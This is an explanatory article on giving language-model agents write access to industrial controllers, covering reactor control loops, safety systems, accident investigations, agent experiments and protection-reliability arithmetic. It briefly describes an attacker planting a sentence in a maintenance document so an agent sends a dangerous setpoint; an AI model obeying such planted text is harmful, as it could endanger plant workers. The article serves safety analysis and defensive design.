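# Letting language model agents act on industrial control systems

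## Industrial control systems, safety layers and what a write does

An industrial control system is the combination of instruments, computers and networks that runs a physical process, such as a power station, a water works or a chemical plant. Engineers use the wider term operational technology (OT) to distinguish this equipment from office information technology. The US government's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2023) also counts building automation and transport systems as OT. Large language models are now used in this setting as agents, meaning models connected to tools so that their output can trigger actions. An agent that only reads plant data can mislead people, but one that writes can also move the equipment, because a write is any command that changes a value, mode, limit or program in a controller.

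How much harm one write can do depends on the process behind the controller and the protection around it. A jacket-cooled chemical reactor illustrates both. Liquid feed flows continuously into a stirred tank, where it reacts and gives off heat. Cold water running through a jacket, a second wall around the tank, carries the heat away. The temperature stays steady while the water removes heat as fast as the reaction releases it. Heat removal grows in proportion to the temperature difference between tank and jacket, but the reaction speeds up roughly exponentially as it gets hotter. Past a certain temperature, the water can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it, and the reaction runs away.

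This happened on 19 December 2007 at T2 Laboratories, a small Florida manufacturer of a petrol additive, where a jacket-cooled reactor burst and killed four people. CSB (2009), the US federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found insufficient cooling to be the only credible cause. The reactor exploded ten minutes after the operator called for help with a cooling problem. T2's procedure started the cooling at about 360 °F (182 °C). In the board's laboratory tests, a second, far more violent reaction began above 390 °F (199 °C), and the temperature then climbed by 2,340 °F a minute. The board could not tell which part of the cooling had failed, but it listed several failures that would each have been enough, including a supply valve stuck shut, a blocked pipe and a faulty temperature reading. A write that shuts the cooling valve has the same physical effect as a valve that sticks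 shut.

### From the sensor to the screen and back

In the example reactor a sensor measures the temperature, say 82 °C, and sends the reading to the controller. Here the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs one machine or unit. A whole refinery would have a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates many local controllers. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, the temperature that the operators want, here 80 °C, and works out how far to open the cooling valve. In its simplest form the rule is:

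valve opening (%) = 40 + 5 × (measured temperature − setpoint)

At 82 °C this gives 50%, so the valve opens further than its usual 40% and more water flows. The multiplier 5 is the gain, a tuning value that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Most real controllers add a term for how long the error has lasted, and some add another for how fast it is changing. The controller repeats the calculation for as long as the process runs. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

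The same reading also goes up to the operator's screen (the human-machine interface, or HMI) and to the historian, a database of past values. If the temperature passes 90 °C, the screen raises an alarm. If the operator types in a new setpoint of 78 °C, the command goes down to the PLC, which stores 78 in place of 80. On the next cycle, the rule gives 60% and the PLC moves the valve to match. The operator's figure goes straight to the valve only in manual mode.

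Engineers usually classify this equipment using the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the company's business systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT).

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, cooling valve |
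| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the temperature loop |
| 2 | Local supervision: operator screens, DCS, and SCADA (remote supervision of scattered sites) | Operator screen and alarms |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian, production management |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Orders, planning, office computers |

The agencies find that predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Working on exported data doesn't require a path down into the plant, but a language model that writes to the PLC needs one that reaches level 1, one level above the valve.

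### The layers that stand behind the controller

The sensor, PLC, valve and screen together form the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the process at its intended conditions. Any part of it can fail, so plants with dangerous processes add protection layers, which are independent means of stopping an upset from becoming an accident. The example reactor has two such layers.

The first is a safety instrumented system (SIS). It has its own pressure sensor, its own small computer (the logic solver) and its own shut-off valve on the feed. When the pressure crosses a fixed limit, the logic solver closes the feed and the reaction runs out of material. Engineers call this protective action a safety function, and an occasion that requires it a demand. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines the SIS to include every device needed for the action, from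 the sensor to the final valve (IEC, 2016). Traditionally, the SIS had no connection to the BPCS. NIST notes that some modern products combine the two and let them exchange data. This matters a good deal once an agent has a path to the BPCS.

A relief valve backs up the SIS. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside the reactor pushes it open. IEC (2018) lists mechanical, pneumatic and hydraulic means of protection like this alongside electronic ones. The valve needs no computer, so a write cannot affect the spring. But a relief valve only protects against the events its designers considered when they chose its size and opening pressure.

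Relief systems failed to prevent two accidents. At a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, a PLC controlled both the cooling water and the vent valve of a reactor. In November 2024 the vent valve failed shut, the contents overheated and the sugar began to decompose. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) records that the separate relief system activated, but would have needed to be four times larger to save the vessel. The pressure reached 237 pounds per square inch in a reactor with a maximum of 75, and the explosion killed two people. The managers had not known that the sugar could react in this way. At T2, employees recalled, the owner had sized the relief device for the gas produced in normal operation, and it opened only at 400 pounds per square inch. CSB judged that a device opening at 75 would probably have prevented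 the disaster, but that one of any size opening at 400 would probably have failed once the second reaction began. It would be unwise to treat the relief valve as a general answer to bad writes, because a write can create a combination of conditions that nobody sized the valve for.

### Failures, attacks and their standards

Functional safety protects against failures and errors, such as a sensor that drifts or an engineer who types 800 instead of 80. Security protects against hostile action, such as an intruder who enters 800 on purpose. Different specialists handle the two, under different standards.

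IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. It covers electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, and IEC (2010) intended it largely as a base for industry-specific standards. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), it sets requirements for an SIS from specification through design and installation to operation and maintenance. It also grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), four bands that limit how often a function may fail dangerously. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *A few reminders about IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 standards* explains that functional safety under IEC 61511 depends on the other protection layers as well as the SIS, so the relief valve contributes to it. IEC 62443 is the main series for security. It grew out of the work of ISA99, a committee of the International Society of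 Automation, and divides a plant into zones joined by controlled conduits.

Functional safety and security are not completely separate, since the second edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement to assess security risks to the SIS. An agent blurs the separation further, because an error and an attack can send the PLC the same write. The model might send 95 °C because it misread a request, which is a matter for functional safety, or because an attacker planted a sentence in a maintenance document, which is a matter for security. A review that covers only one of these will miss the other cause.

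### How an agent reaches a controller

A language model usually acts on an industrial control system through a tool call and an industrial protocol. In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) built a complete example on a real Siemens PLC using OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between machines from different makers. An OPC UA server on the PLC presents each variable as a node with an identifier and a data type, which a client program can read or overwrite.

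The model receives the operator's request and standing instructions that list the available nodes and the credentials for each machine. It responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. Hofmann and colleagues offered three functions: read a value, write a value, or adjust a value by an amount or a percentage. For "Reduce the temperature by 10 %" the correct call is an adjustment of minus 10 percent. Ordinary software then opens the connection, does the arithmetic and changes the node. It returns the result to the model, which either replies to the operator or makes another call. Because the model only produces text and separate software acts on it, a check could be placed between the two, though this experiment had none.

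The researchers gave 50 commands to each of five models and counted a command as correct only if every value came out right. The models scored between 90% and 98%, with 15 failures in 250 attempts. In one of these, the model asked the operator to confirm what it had understood, which few people would call a failure on a live plant. In the other 14, the model changed something wrongly. The most common fault, with nine cases, was usually a lost minus sign. For example, when told to reduce a motor's speed by 10, GPT-5 increased it by 10. Another model took "drop motorspeed 5" as an order to set the speed to 5, and in three cases a model ran its tools twice.

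The models date from 2025, and the setup had only four variables. Newer models probably make these errors less often, so the percentages should carry little weight in a decision today. The kind of error is more informative. Each wrong write was a valid command, with a legitimate node and a plausible number, and nothing about it would have caused the PLC to reject it.

The same request may also produce a different call the next time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random. CISA and ASD’s ACSC say engineers normally build in this randomness. An operator can turn it off so that the software always picks the most likely piece, but small numerical differences on shared servers or different earlier messages can still change the output. A PLC program, by contrast, does the same thing every time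 it has the same inputs and stored values. One good result from an agent is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt, and a test has to repeat the same case many times to be informative.

### What one wrong write can do

Suppose the reactor is steady at 80 °C and the operator asks the agent to lower the setpoint by 15 degrees. The minus sign goes missing, and the PLC receives 95 instead of 65. The control rule now gives 40 + 5 × (80 − 95), which is below zero, so the controller, working as configured, closes the cooling valve completely and keeps it closed until the reactor passes 87 °C.

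The table orders the kinds of write by how far their effects reach and how hard they are to undo.

| Write | What it changes | What one wrong write could do to the reactor | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | The target of one loop | The cooling valve closes while the reactor heats towards 95 °C | Send the old value, if the reaction is still within reach of the cooling |
| Tuning value | How strongly the loop reacts | With a gain of 0.5 instead of 5, the valve opens to 45% at 90 °C, where it should open to 90% | Easy, but the fault may stay hidden until the next upset |
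| Operating mode | Whether the loop acts at all | In manual mode the valve stays at 40% however hot the reactor gets | Easy, once somebody notices |
| Alarm limit | When the operators learn of trouble | With the limit at 190 °C instead of 90 °C, the screen stays quiet during a runaway | The limit is easy to restore, the lost minutes are not |
| Bypass of a protection | Whether a protective action can happen | The feed stays open when the pressure crosses its limit | Easy in principle, but bypasses tend to stay in place |
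| Controller program | Everything the PLC does | New logic closes the valve when it should open it, and may disturb every other loop on the same PLC | Engineers must reload a trusted copy and test it, perhaps with the plant stopped |
| Safety system | The last automatic protection | The safety function no longer closes the feed, and nobody finds out before a test or a demand | Engineers must verify the safety function again before anyone relies on it |

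The order is a rule of thumb, since changing a setpoint on a reactor close to its limit can do more damage than loading a new program on an idle pump. Undoing a write also differs from undoing its physical effects, because restoring the old value takes a second but won't stop a reaction that has already run away. At T2, the violent second reaction began 30 °F (about 17 °C) above the temperature at which cooling started. The wrong write described above raised the setpoint by nearly as much, 15 °C.

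The recorded accidents behind these rows show that the effects are real, though none involved an agent. In 2006, managers at Synthron, a chemical company in North Carolina, scaled up a recipe and put all of the extra monomer into the first charge. According to the CSB, this more than doubled the rate of heat release, beyond what the condenser could remove, and the explosion killed one worker and injured 14. The amount of monomer in the first charge was a wrong operating value, the same kind of error as a wrong setpoint.

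The Louisville plant had no alarms on its safe operating limits. Temperature and pressure both exceeded those limits. The site's procedure called for evacuation at that point, but the staff stayed inside to look for the fault. The CSB blames poor training as well as the missing alarms. A write that moves an alarm limit out of range would put a well-equipped plant in much the same position, because the alarm would not sound when it should.

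The bypass row has the clearest precedent. At the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, an interlock was supposed to keep a reactive residue out of a vessel until the vessel held clean solvent at a safe temperature. Staff overrode it during a difficult start-up, as they had in earlier runs with their managers' knowledge, and then forgot to add the solvent. The vessel exploded and killed two workers. CSB (2011) names the override as a principal cause. The override alone had done no harm in the earlier runs, which is probably why staff kept using it.

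### Degrees of authority

Plant owners can give an agent one of four degrees of authority. The highest three follow *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that language models propose in plants.

A read-only agent receives plant data and reports on it, so it needs no connection back into the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant.

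An advisory agent has no more access than that, but it recommends actions, such as having the operator check the water flow or call an engineer. A person at the screen still makes any write. Bad advice can still lead to a bad write, so the agent's having no write connection is only part of the protection.

A supervised agent proposes a specific change, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. Full supervision means that the person sees the change itself, such as "setpoint: 80 to 95", and can refuse it. In the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, a human gave every command, but nobody saw the tool call before it ran, and the operator who asked for a reduction got an increase.

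A constrained autonomous agent acts without approval, but it can take only actions on a fixed list, each within a fixed range. For the reactor, the only permitted action might be changing the temperature setpoint, between 76 and 82 °C and at most once every ten minutes. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, since the model might not follow limits that exist only in its instructions. Misra and colleagues add that the agent's authority may shrink during an episode, for instance when a sensor becomes doubtful, but may never grow because the model claims that it needs more.

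An owner can set the degree separately for each row of the table. The same agent might change the setpoint between 76 and 82 °C on its own, need approval to change a tuning value, and have no route to the safety system. But even the narrowest range doesn't account for the state of the plant. A setpoint of 82 °C is harmless when the jacket is clean and the water is cold, but it may be too high in August, when the water is warm and there is scale in the jacket.

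## Deciding whether an agent should write at all

Before choosing how closely to supervise an agent, an owner has to decide whether it should write to controllers at all. Much of what a language model does well, such as searching manuals, summarising logs and explaining alarms, needs no connection to a controller. An owner who refuses write access therefore loses only the added benefit of letting the agent act on its own conclusions, and the decision depends on whether that benefit justifies the new ways the agent could do harm. Official guidance and the known errors of language models support refusing, while the case for granting access draws mostly on plants where a different kind of AI has adjusted valves and cooling equipment for years.

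### The case for staying read-only

The main official statement of the cautious view is the joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 with seven other agencies. The agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their nonbinding advice to owners of critical infrastructure has four principles: understanding AI, considering whether the plant needs it, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafes.

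The agencies' bluntest warning is about reliability. Because a language model can invent a plausible but false answer, they say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They don't define a safety decision. Closing the feed when pressure is high is clearly one, and so is bypassing the function that closes it. A setpoint change is harder to classify, since the same small increase can be routine or dangerous depending on the state of the cooling. An owner who follows this advice will probably have to prohibit more than writes to the safety system.

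For everything else, the agencies don't call for a ban but advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI systems may respond too slowly. They warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before the operators notice. Every AI-enabled process should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Reverting to manual operation works only if somebody can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills.

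They place language models at the business levels of the Purdue model as a description of common practice, not as a rule. For local controllers, they describe a different kind of AI, small predictive models trained in advance for jobs such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads.

The guidance's most useful advice for this decision is that the owner should ask whether an established technology would meet the need before turning to AI. Using an agent to hold the example reactor at 80 °C would fail this test, because the PLC already does it with one line of arithmetic. The agencies illustrate the assessment with a fictional operator who wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator writes down the problem, the requirements and the measures of success, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The system only reads data, and the risk listed is that staff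 replace equipment too early.

### What write access might gain

Supporters of write access usually begin with the shortage of staff. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, cite an estimate that more than 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. They also point to rare faults, which operators have little practice handling and often face under time pressure during a flood of alarms. A model that can consult the procedures and reason about an unfamiliar combination of symptoms might help a good deal.

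But this is an argument for a good adviser at least as much as for an agent with write access. Write access helps only when carrying out the advice is the bottleneck, as it was at Google's data centres when operators had to implement an AI system's cooling recommendations by hand.

An agent may respond sooner than a person watching several screens, but it loses much of that advantage if a person must approve each change. The PLC and the safety function already handle events too fast for any person, and both are much faster than a language model.

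A better argument for letting an agent write is that people make mistakes too. People chose the recipe at Synthron and overrode the interlock at Bayer CropScience. An agent that made fewer errors than a tired operator would improve safety, even if it occasionally dropped a minus sign. The published evidence doesn't settle whether agents make fewer errors. Hofmann and colleagues tested no human operators, so their results don't show how the models compare with people.

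### Learned controllers that have run plants

The best evidence that trained software can safely have write access comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Changes in the weather and the feed kept disturbing one distillation column. Neither the DCS nor advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to coordinate several control loops, could keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

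The plant and Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, started work on a learned controller in 2020. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura's account of the steps. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it, so its early mistakes did not affect the plant. Engineers then examined the controller's behaviour and retrained it if they could not explain what it did or saw no clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The controller began setting the valves itself only after this trial.

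Yokogawa (2022) announced the first autonomous run, which lasted 35 days. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over and no product was off specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had officially adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and according to Sakura, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura also says the controller "was never the only safety barrier". It works within rule-based limits, the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off.

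In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators later grew comfortable with it. But relying on a person to intervene is difficult, because an operator can't easily tell whether a strange move is ingenious or a mistake.

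Yokogawa published one of these accounts and sponsored the other, so neither is independent. But the speakers work at the plant, and a company is unlikely to keep a troublesome controller on a production column for four years. The saving applies to one column that conventional automation had failed to manage. Sakura said the team chose not to change the loops that already worked well, which amounts to applying the agencies' test of established technology.

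Google's data centres followed a similar path from advice to control. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. The system made recommendations, which operators said took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which acted directly. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted ones to the site. Savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The engineers had confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

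Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discarded any action it had low confidence in. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits. Software continuously monitored the safety constraints, kept the cloud and the site in constant communication, and moved the plant to a neutral state if the AI broke a constraint. The handover was gradual, conventional rules were available as a backup, and an operator could override the AI at any time.

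It is unclear whether the system is still running. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, which is weak evidence that it is. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for estimating what operators would save at their own sites. The same caution applies to the steam savings reported at Yokkaichi.

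### What does not carry over to language models

The Yokkaichi controller can only move two valves, whereas a language model with a general write function can write to any node the function reaches. The learned controllers take in only measurements, while a language model also reads text, which an attacker may have planted. Yokogawa trained its controller on a simulation of the column it would run, and the previous version was available if a new one performed poorly. A general-purpose language model has had no such training, and a vendor hosting it may replace it with another version.

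DeepMind's system also calculated a confidence level for each action before choosing one. A language model will give a confidence figure if asked, but it generates that figure as it does any other text, so the owner would have to test how well it matches the model's real error rate.

The arrangements around the two controllers transfer much better, especially the limits set outside the controller, the conventional fallback, and the months of giving advice before taking control. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs that also split the work between a language model and a fast conventional controller. The model supervises, changing targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, while the controller keeps the process stable. If a call to the model fails, the controller continues with the last value it received.

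In the example reactor, the agent would choose the setpoint and the PLC would go on calculating the valve opening. Du and Chan's argument for why this can be stable starts from a simple bound:

error in valve opening ≤ L × error in setpoint

L measures how strongly the control rule responds to the setpoint. In the reactor's rule it is 5, so a setpoint that is wrong by 2 degrees moves the valve at most 10 percentage points from where it should be. Control engineers have established methods for showing that a loop withstands a disturbance of limited size, and these methods also apply to the model's errors if those errors are limited.

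The weak point is the condition that the agent's error is bounded. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and they allow for cases where very large ones are not especially rare. A lost minus sign that turns 65 °C into 95 °C is an error of 30 degrees, or 150 points of valve opening, which is more than the valve's entire travel. A limit enforced outside the model bounds the error. If the agent can choose only between 76 and 82 °C, and the right value lies in that range, it can be wrong by no more than 6 degrees and the valve by no more than 30 points. The admission check, which tests each proposed write against the plant's present state, determines whether the plant can tolerate 30 points at that moment. Du and Chan call their result a design template and not a theorem, and regard the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

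### Experiments with language models on real equipment

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the more ambitious arrangement, in which the model replaces the conventional controller. Their study, published in July 2025, used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan blowing on one to imitate a fault. The model had to hold the average temperature at a target by choosing each heater's power for the next 30 seconds.

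Two agents checked each proposal. One judged whether it would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and the other whether the powers lay between 0 and 0.3 watts. A rejected proposal went back to the model with a request to revise it, a step called reprompting. After a fixed number of rounds, the software applied the best action available. The researchers' general design instead hands over to a cautious fallback or a person when no proposal passes. A real plant would need that version, because otherwise the software still writes to the control system after a run of rejected proposals.

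The baseline was a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which uses a fuller version of the reactor's control rule. The table gives time-weighted average error, where lower is better.

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2.12 |

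Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar to PID, which is generous. The best model's error was about a third larger than PID's on the real heaters and nearly three times as large in simulation. The simulation also favoured the models, because the researchers paused the simulated heaters while the model worked. On the real heaters, which kept changing, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. By then the readings were out of date, which led to more rejections and still longer delays.

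The researchers say reprompting was critical to the heater task, but their table of heater results includes no run without it. The closest measurement is from a separate planning task, in which the model had to find a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation. On the largest maps, with 25 states and 300 permitted transitions, GPT-4o found a valid route on the first attempt 80% of the time, and within five further attempts every time. Llama 3.2 improved only from 25% to 30%. When reprompted, the models often repeated routes they had already tried, despite instructions to avoid them. Retrying seems to help mainly when a model is already nearly right.

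This task also fails the test of established technology, because breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, always finds the shortest route through such a map. The researchers' prompt listed this algorithm among the agent's skills.

Some of the heater failures were errors in physics. A model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, ignored heat lost to the air, or did in one large step a calculation that needed many small ones. Its forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high. These models are old, and current ones would probably avoid most such errors. The case for PID on a simple loop is more durable, because a PID controller repeats a small, predictable calculation many times before a language model finishes one answer. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice where delay matters, and suggest that language models start as advisers on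 non-critical matters.

Hofmann and colleagues left the fast control to conventional equipment. After the tests on a Siemens PLC described earlier, they moved their agent to a working machine where a robot sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of cable. An operator speaks a request, a program transcribes it, and a small language model running on local hardware produces the tool calls. "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed" becomes two writes, one to raise the application speed by 20% and one to start the coating sequence. The PLC then passes the job to the robot.

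The machine stores a minimum and a maximum for each parameter, and the model can read them, but the researchers describe no check between the model and the PLC to enforce those limits. They mention human approval only as something an owner could add. The operator hears what the agent has done after the process has started. That may be acceptable on a coating machine, where the usual result of an error is a spoiled cable, provided that separate protection keeps people away from the robot. On the example reactor, the same design would let a misheard number reach the cooling valve unchecked. The accuracy figures come from the test PLC and exclude speech recognition errors.

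### Deployments and research in 2026

Operators have published few reports of language models writing to running plants. Some plants may have connected them without reporting it, so the small number of reports is weak evidence of how many plants have done so. But an owner deciding today has no long public operating record to consult like the one for the column at Yokkaichi.

Vendors are more forthcoming, but neither of the two pieces discussed here is an operator's account of an agent with write access. *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online, September 2026) announces agents that detect production problems and help frontline teams resolve them. The company cites the retirement of experienced operators, but the work it describes is mainly advisory. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (MIT Technology Review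 Insights, 2026) promotes digital twins, which are simulations matched to a particular plant. MIT Technology Review Insights produced it with the software company AVEVA, and the magazine's editorial staff did not write it.

Research designs go further and let agents issue commands. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents receive descriptions of plant events from a digital twin and return control commands in a fixed format. The format excludes malformed commands, but a correctly formatted command can still be wrong. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), agents call skills, which are ready-made operations that a machine provides. This is a sensible way to narrow write access because the agent selects an operation without handling its details, though it can still select the wrong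 one.

Two other studies cover specific kinds of write, namely tuning values and controller programs. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a small language model that proposes tuning values and often succeeds at the first recommendation. Its benchmark left out measurement noise and the physical limits of valves, among other things, and the researchers advise plants to keep a separate validation step. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested controller programs written by language models against simulated machinery in 100 tasks. Programs that had passed a common check of their form and their inputs and outputs still failed tasks or broke safety conditions once the simulated machinery responded. A program that looks correct on inspection therefore needs to be tested against a plant model before anyone loads it.

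### Questions for each kind of write

The owner should first ask what would be gained by letting the agent write to the control system instead of advising a person. If there is a real gain, the owner should check whether a conventional controller, or a learned one built for that single task, could deliver it. The owner also needs to know whether a wrong value could do harm before someone noticed it, and whether the staff could run the process without the agent that same day.

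Each kind of write raises a different question. The last column gives a judgement, based on the evidence so far, for a plant where an error could injure someone.

| Write | Question to settle first | Answer on present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Can software outside the model hold the value to a range that the plant can tolerate in its present state? | Possibly, on a slow loop with a demonstrated gain |
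| Tuning value | Who tests the new value against disturbances before the loop depends on it? | The agent proposes, an engineer tests and applies |
| Operating mode | Who or what controls the process after the switch? | The agent proposes, an operator switches |
| Alarm limit | If the new limit is wrong, what else would warn the operators in time? | The agent proposes, through the plant's normal change procedure |
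| Bypass of a protection | What protects the plant during the bypass, and who will remove it? | No write access |
| Controller program | Has the program run against a simulated plant, faults included? | The agent drafts offline, engineers test and load |
| Safety system | Does any task require the agent to have a route to it? | No write access, and no route |

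## Working out how reliable the protection must be

An owner who lets an agent change setpoints relies on the safety function and the relief valve to protect the plant when a change goes wrong. Engineers specified both for a plant without an agent, based on an estimate of how often each would be needed. The agent adds a new reason they might be needed. Checking whether the existing protection is still reliable enough takes only simple arithmetic, but one of the numbers is hard to obtain.

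### From a hazard study to an accident frequency

The work starts with a hazard study, usually a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. For each deviation they record the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards. The safety consultancy Kenexis says in a podcast on IEC 61511 that the study must cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. For the example reactor, the team would list "too little cooling", with causes such as a stuck valve or a faulty temperature reading. A study that predates the agent won't include the agent sending a setpoint of 95 °C instead of 65 °C, so the team has to reopen the study before the agent gets write access.

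The study yields a list of possible accidents. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the 1990s, then estimates how often each one would happen. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on safety integrity level determination for safety instrumented systems* (2020) puts the work in roughly this order:

1. The company sets a tolerable frequency for the accident.
2. The team lists every initiating cause and estimates how many times a year each one occurs.
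3. They list the protection layers that could stop the accident and estimate the probability that each fails when the plant needs it.
4. They multiply the frequency of each cause by those probabilities and add up the results.
5. They compare the total with the tolerable frequency. If the total is too high, the gap shows how much more reliable the protection must be.

For one cause and two layers, the calculation is:

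accident frequency = frequency of the cause × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2

The figures for the example reactor are illustrative, and no plant should copy them. Suppose the company tolerates one burst vessel per reactor every 100,000 years, which would average one a century across 1,000 such reactors. The control loop fails dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The safety function fails to close the feed on 1 demand in 200 (0.005), and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100 (0.01).

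0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 a year

That is 5 accidents in a million years, half of the tolerable 10. A real study would list more causes, and each would add to the total. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that in heat-producing reactions, losing any single utility, such as cooling or stirring, may start a runaway.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an explanation by the IEC, requires the same independence between the control system and the safety function. A single fault that disabled both would make the true frequency far higher than the calculated one.

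LOPA is a rough method, and companies don't have to use it. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), by some of LOPA's originators, notes that hazard study teams commonly judge most accident scenarios without numbers, often very well. But that judgement comes from experience, and few teams have any experience of an agent's errors. A rough calculation is probably the better guide here, if only because it makes the team write down its assumptions about the agent.

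For an agent, the most important step is adding up the causes of an accident. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, draws on 20 years of reviewing such studies, many of them for HSE. His example is a petrol tank that ships fill about 50 times a year, modelled on the one whose overflow caused a huge explosion at Buncefield, England, in 2005. He lists five causes of an overflow, including a level gauge that sticks and an operator who opens the valves to the wrong tank. When he assesses the causes one at a time, the worst requires an extra safety function that fails on no more than 1 demand in 60, but all five together require one that fails on no more than 1 in about 220.

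An owner who assesses the agent on a separate sheet would make the same mistake. Suppose an agent on the example reactor caused 0.15 demands a year. The agent would account for 7.5 accidents in a million years and the control loop for 5, so each would pass on its own sheet. Together they would account for 12.5, which is over the reactor's limit of 10.

### Safety integrity levels and the once-a-year line

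The safety function's 0.005 is its PFDavg, the average probability that it fails when a demand comes. Engineers use an average because a safety function spends most of its life doing nothing. The shut-off valve might seize in March without anyone noticing until the annual test in December, so the chance that a hidden failure is present grows from one test to the next. If engineers test the whole function at regular intervals, and any one hidden failure disables it, the failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average:

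PFDavg ≈ dangerous failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

With one test a year, a PFDavg of 0.005 corresponds to 0.01 dangerous failures a year, or one in a century.

Safety integrity levels divide such figures into bands. The table follows *Concepts and Requirements*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The last column converts failures per hour into years.

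| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | The same as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The reactor's safety function is in the SIL 2 band. In Chambers's example, adding up the causes raised the tank's required protection from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

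IEC 61508 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. At lower rates, engineers' tests usually reveal a hidden failure before the function is needed, so testing more often makes the function more dependable. At higher rates, a demand is likely to come before the next test, so the interval between tests matters much less than how often the function fails. At the highest rates, every failure leads to an accident unless another layer of protection stops it. *Hazardous event rate*, from the engineering blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that even then accidents can't outnumber the safety function's dangerous failures.

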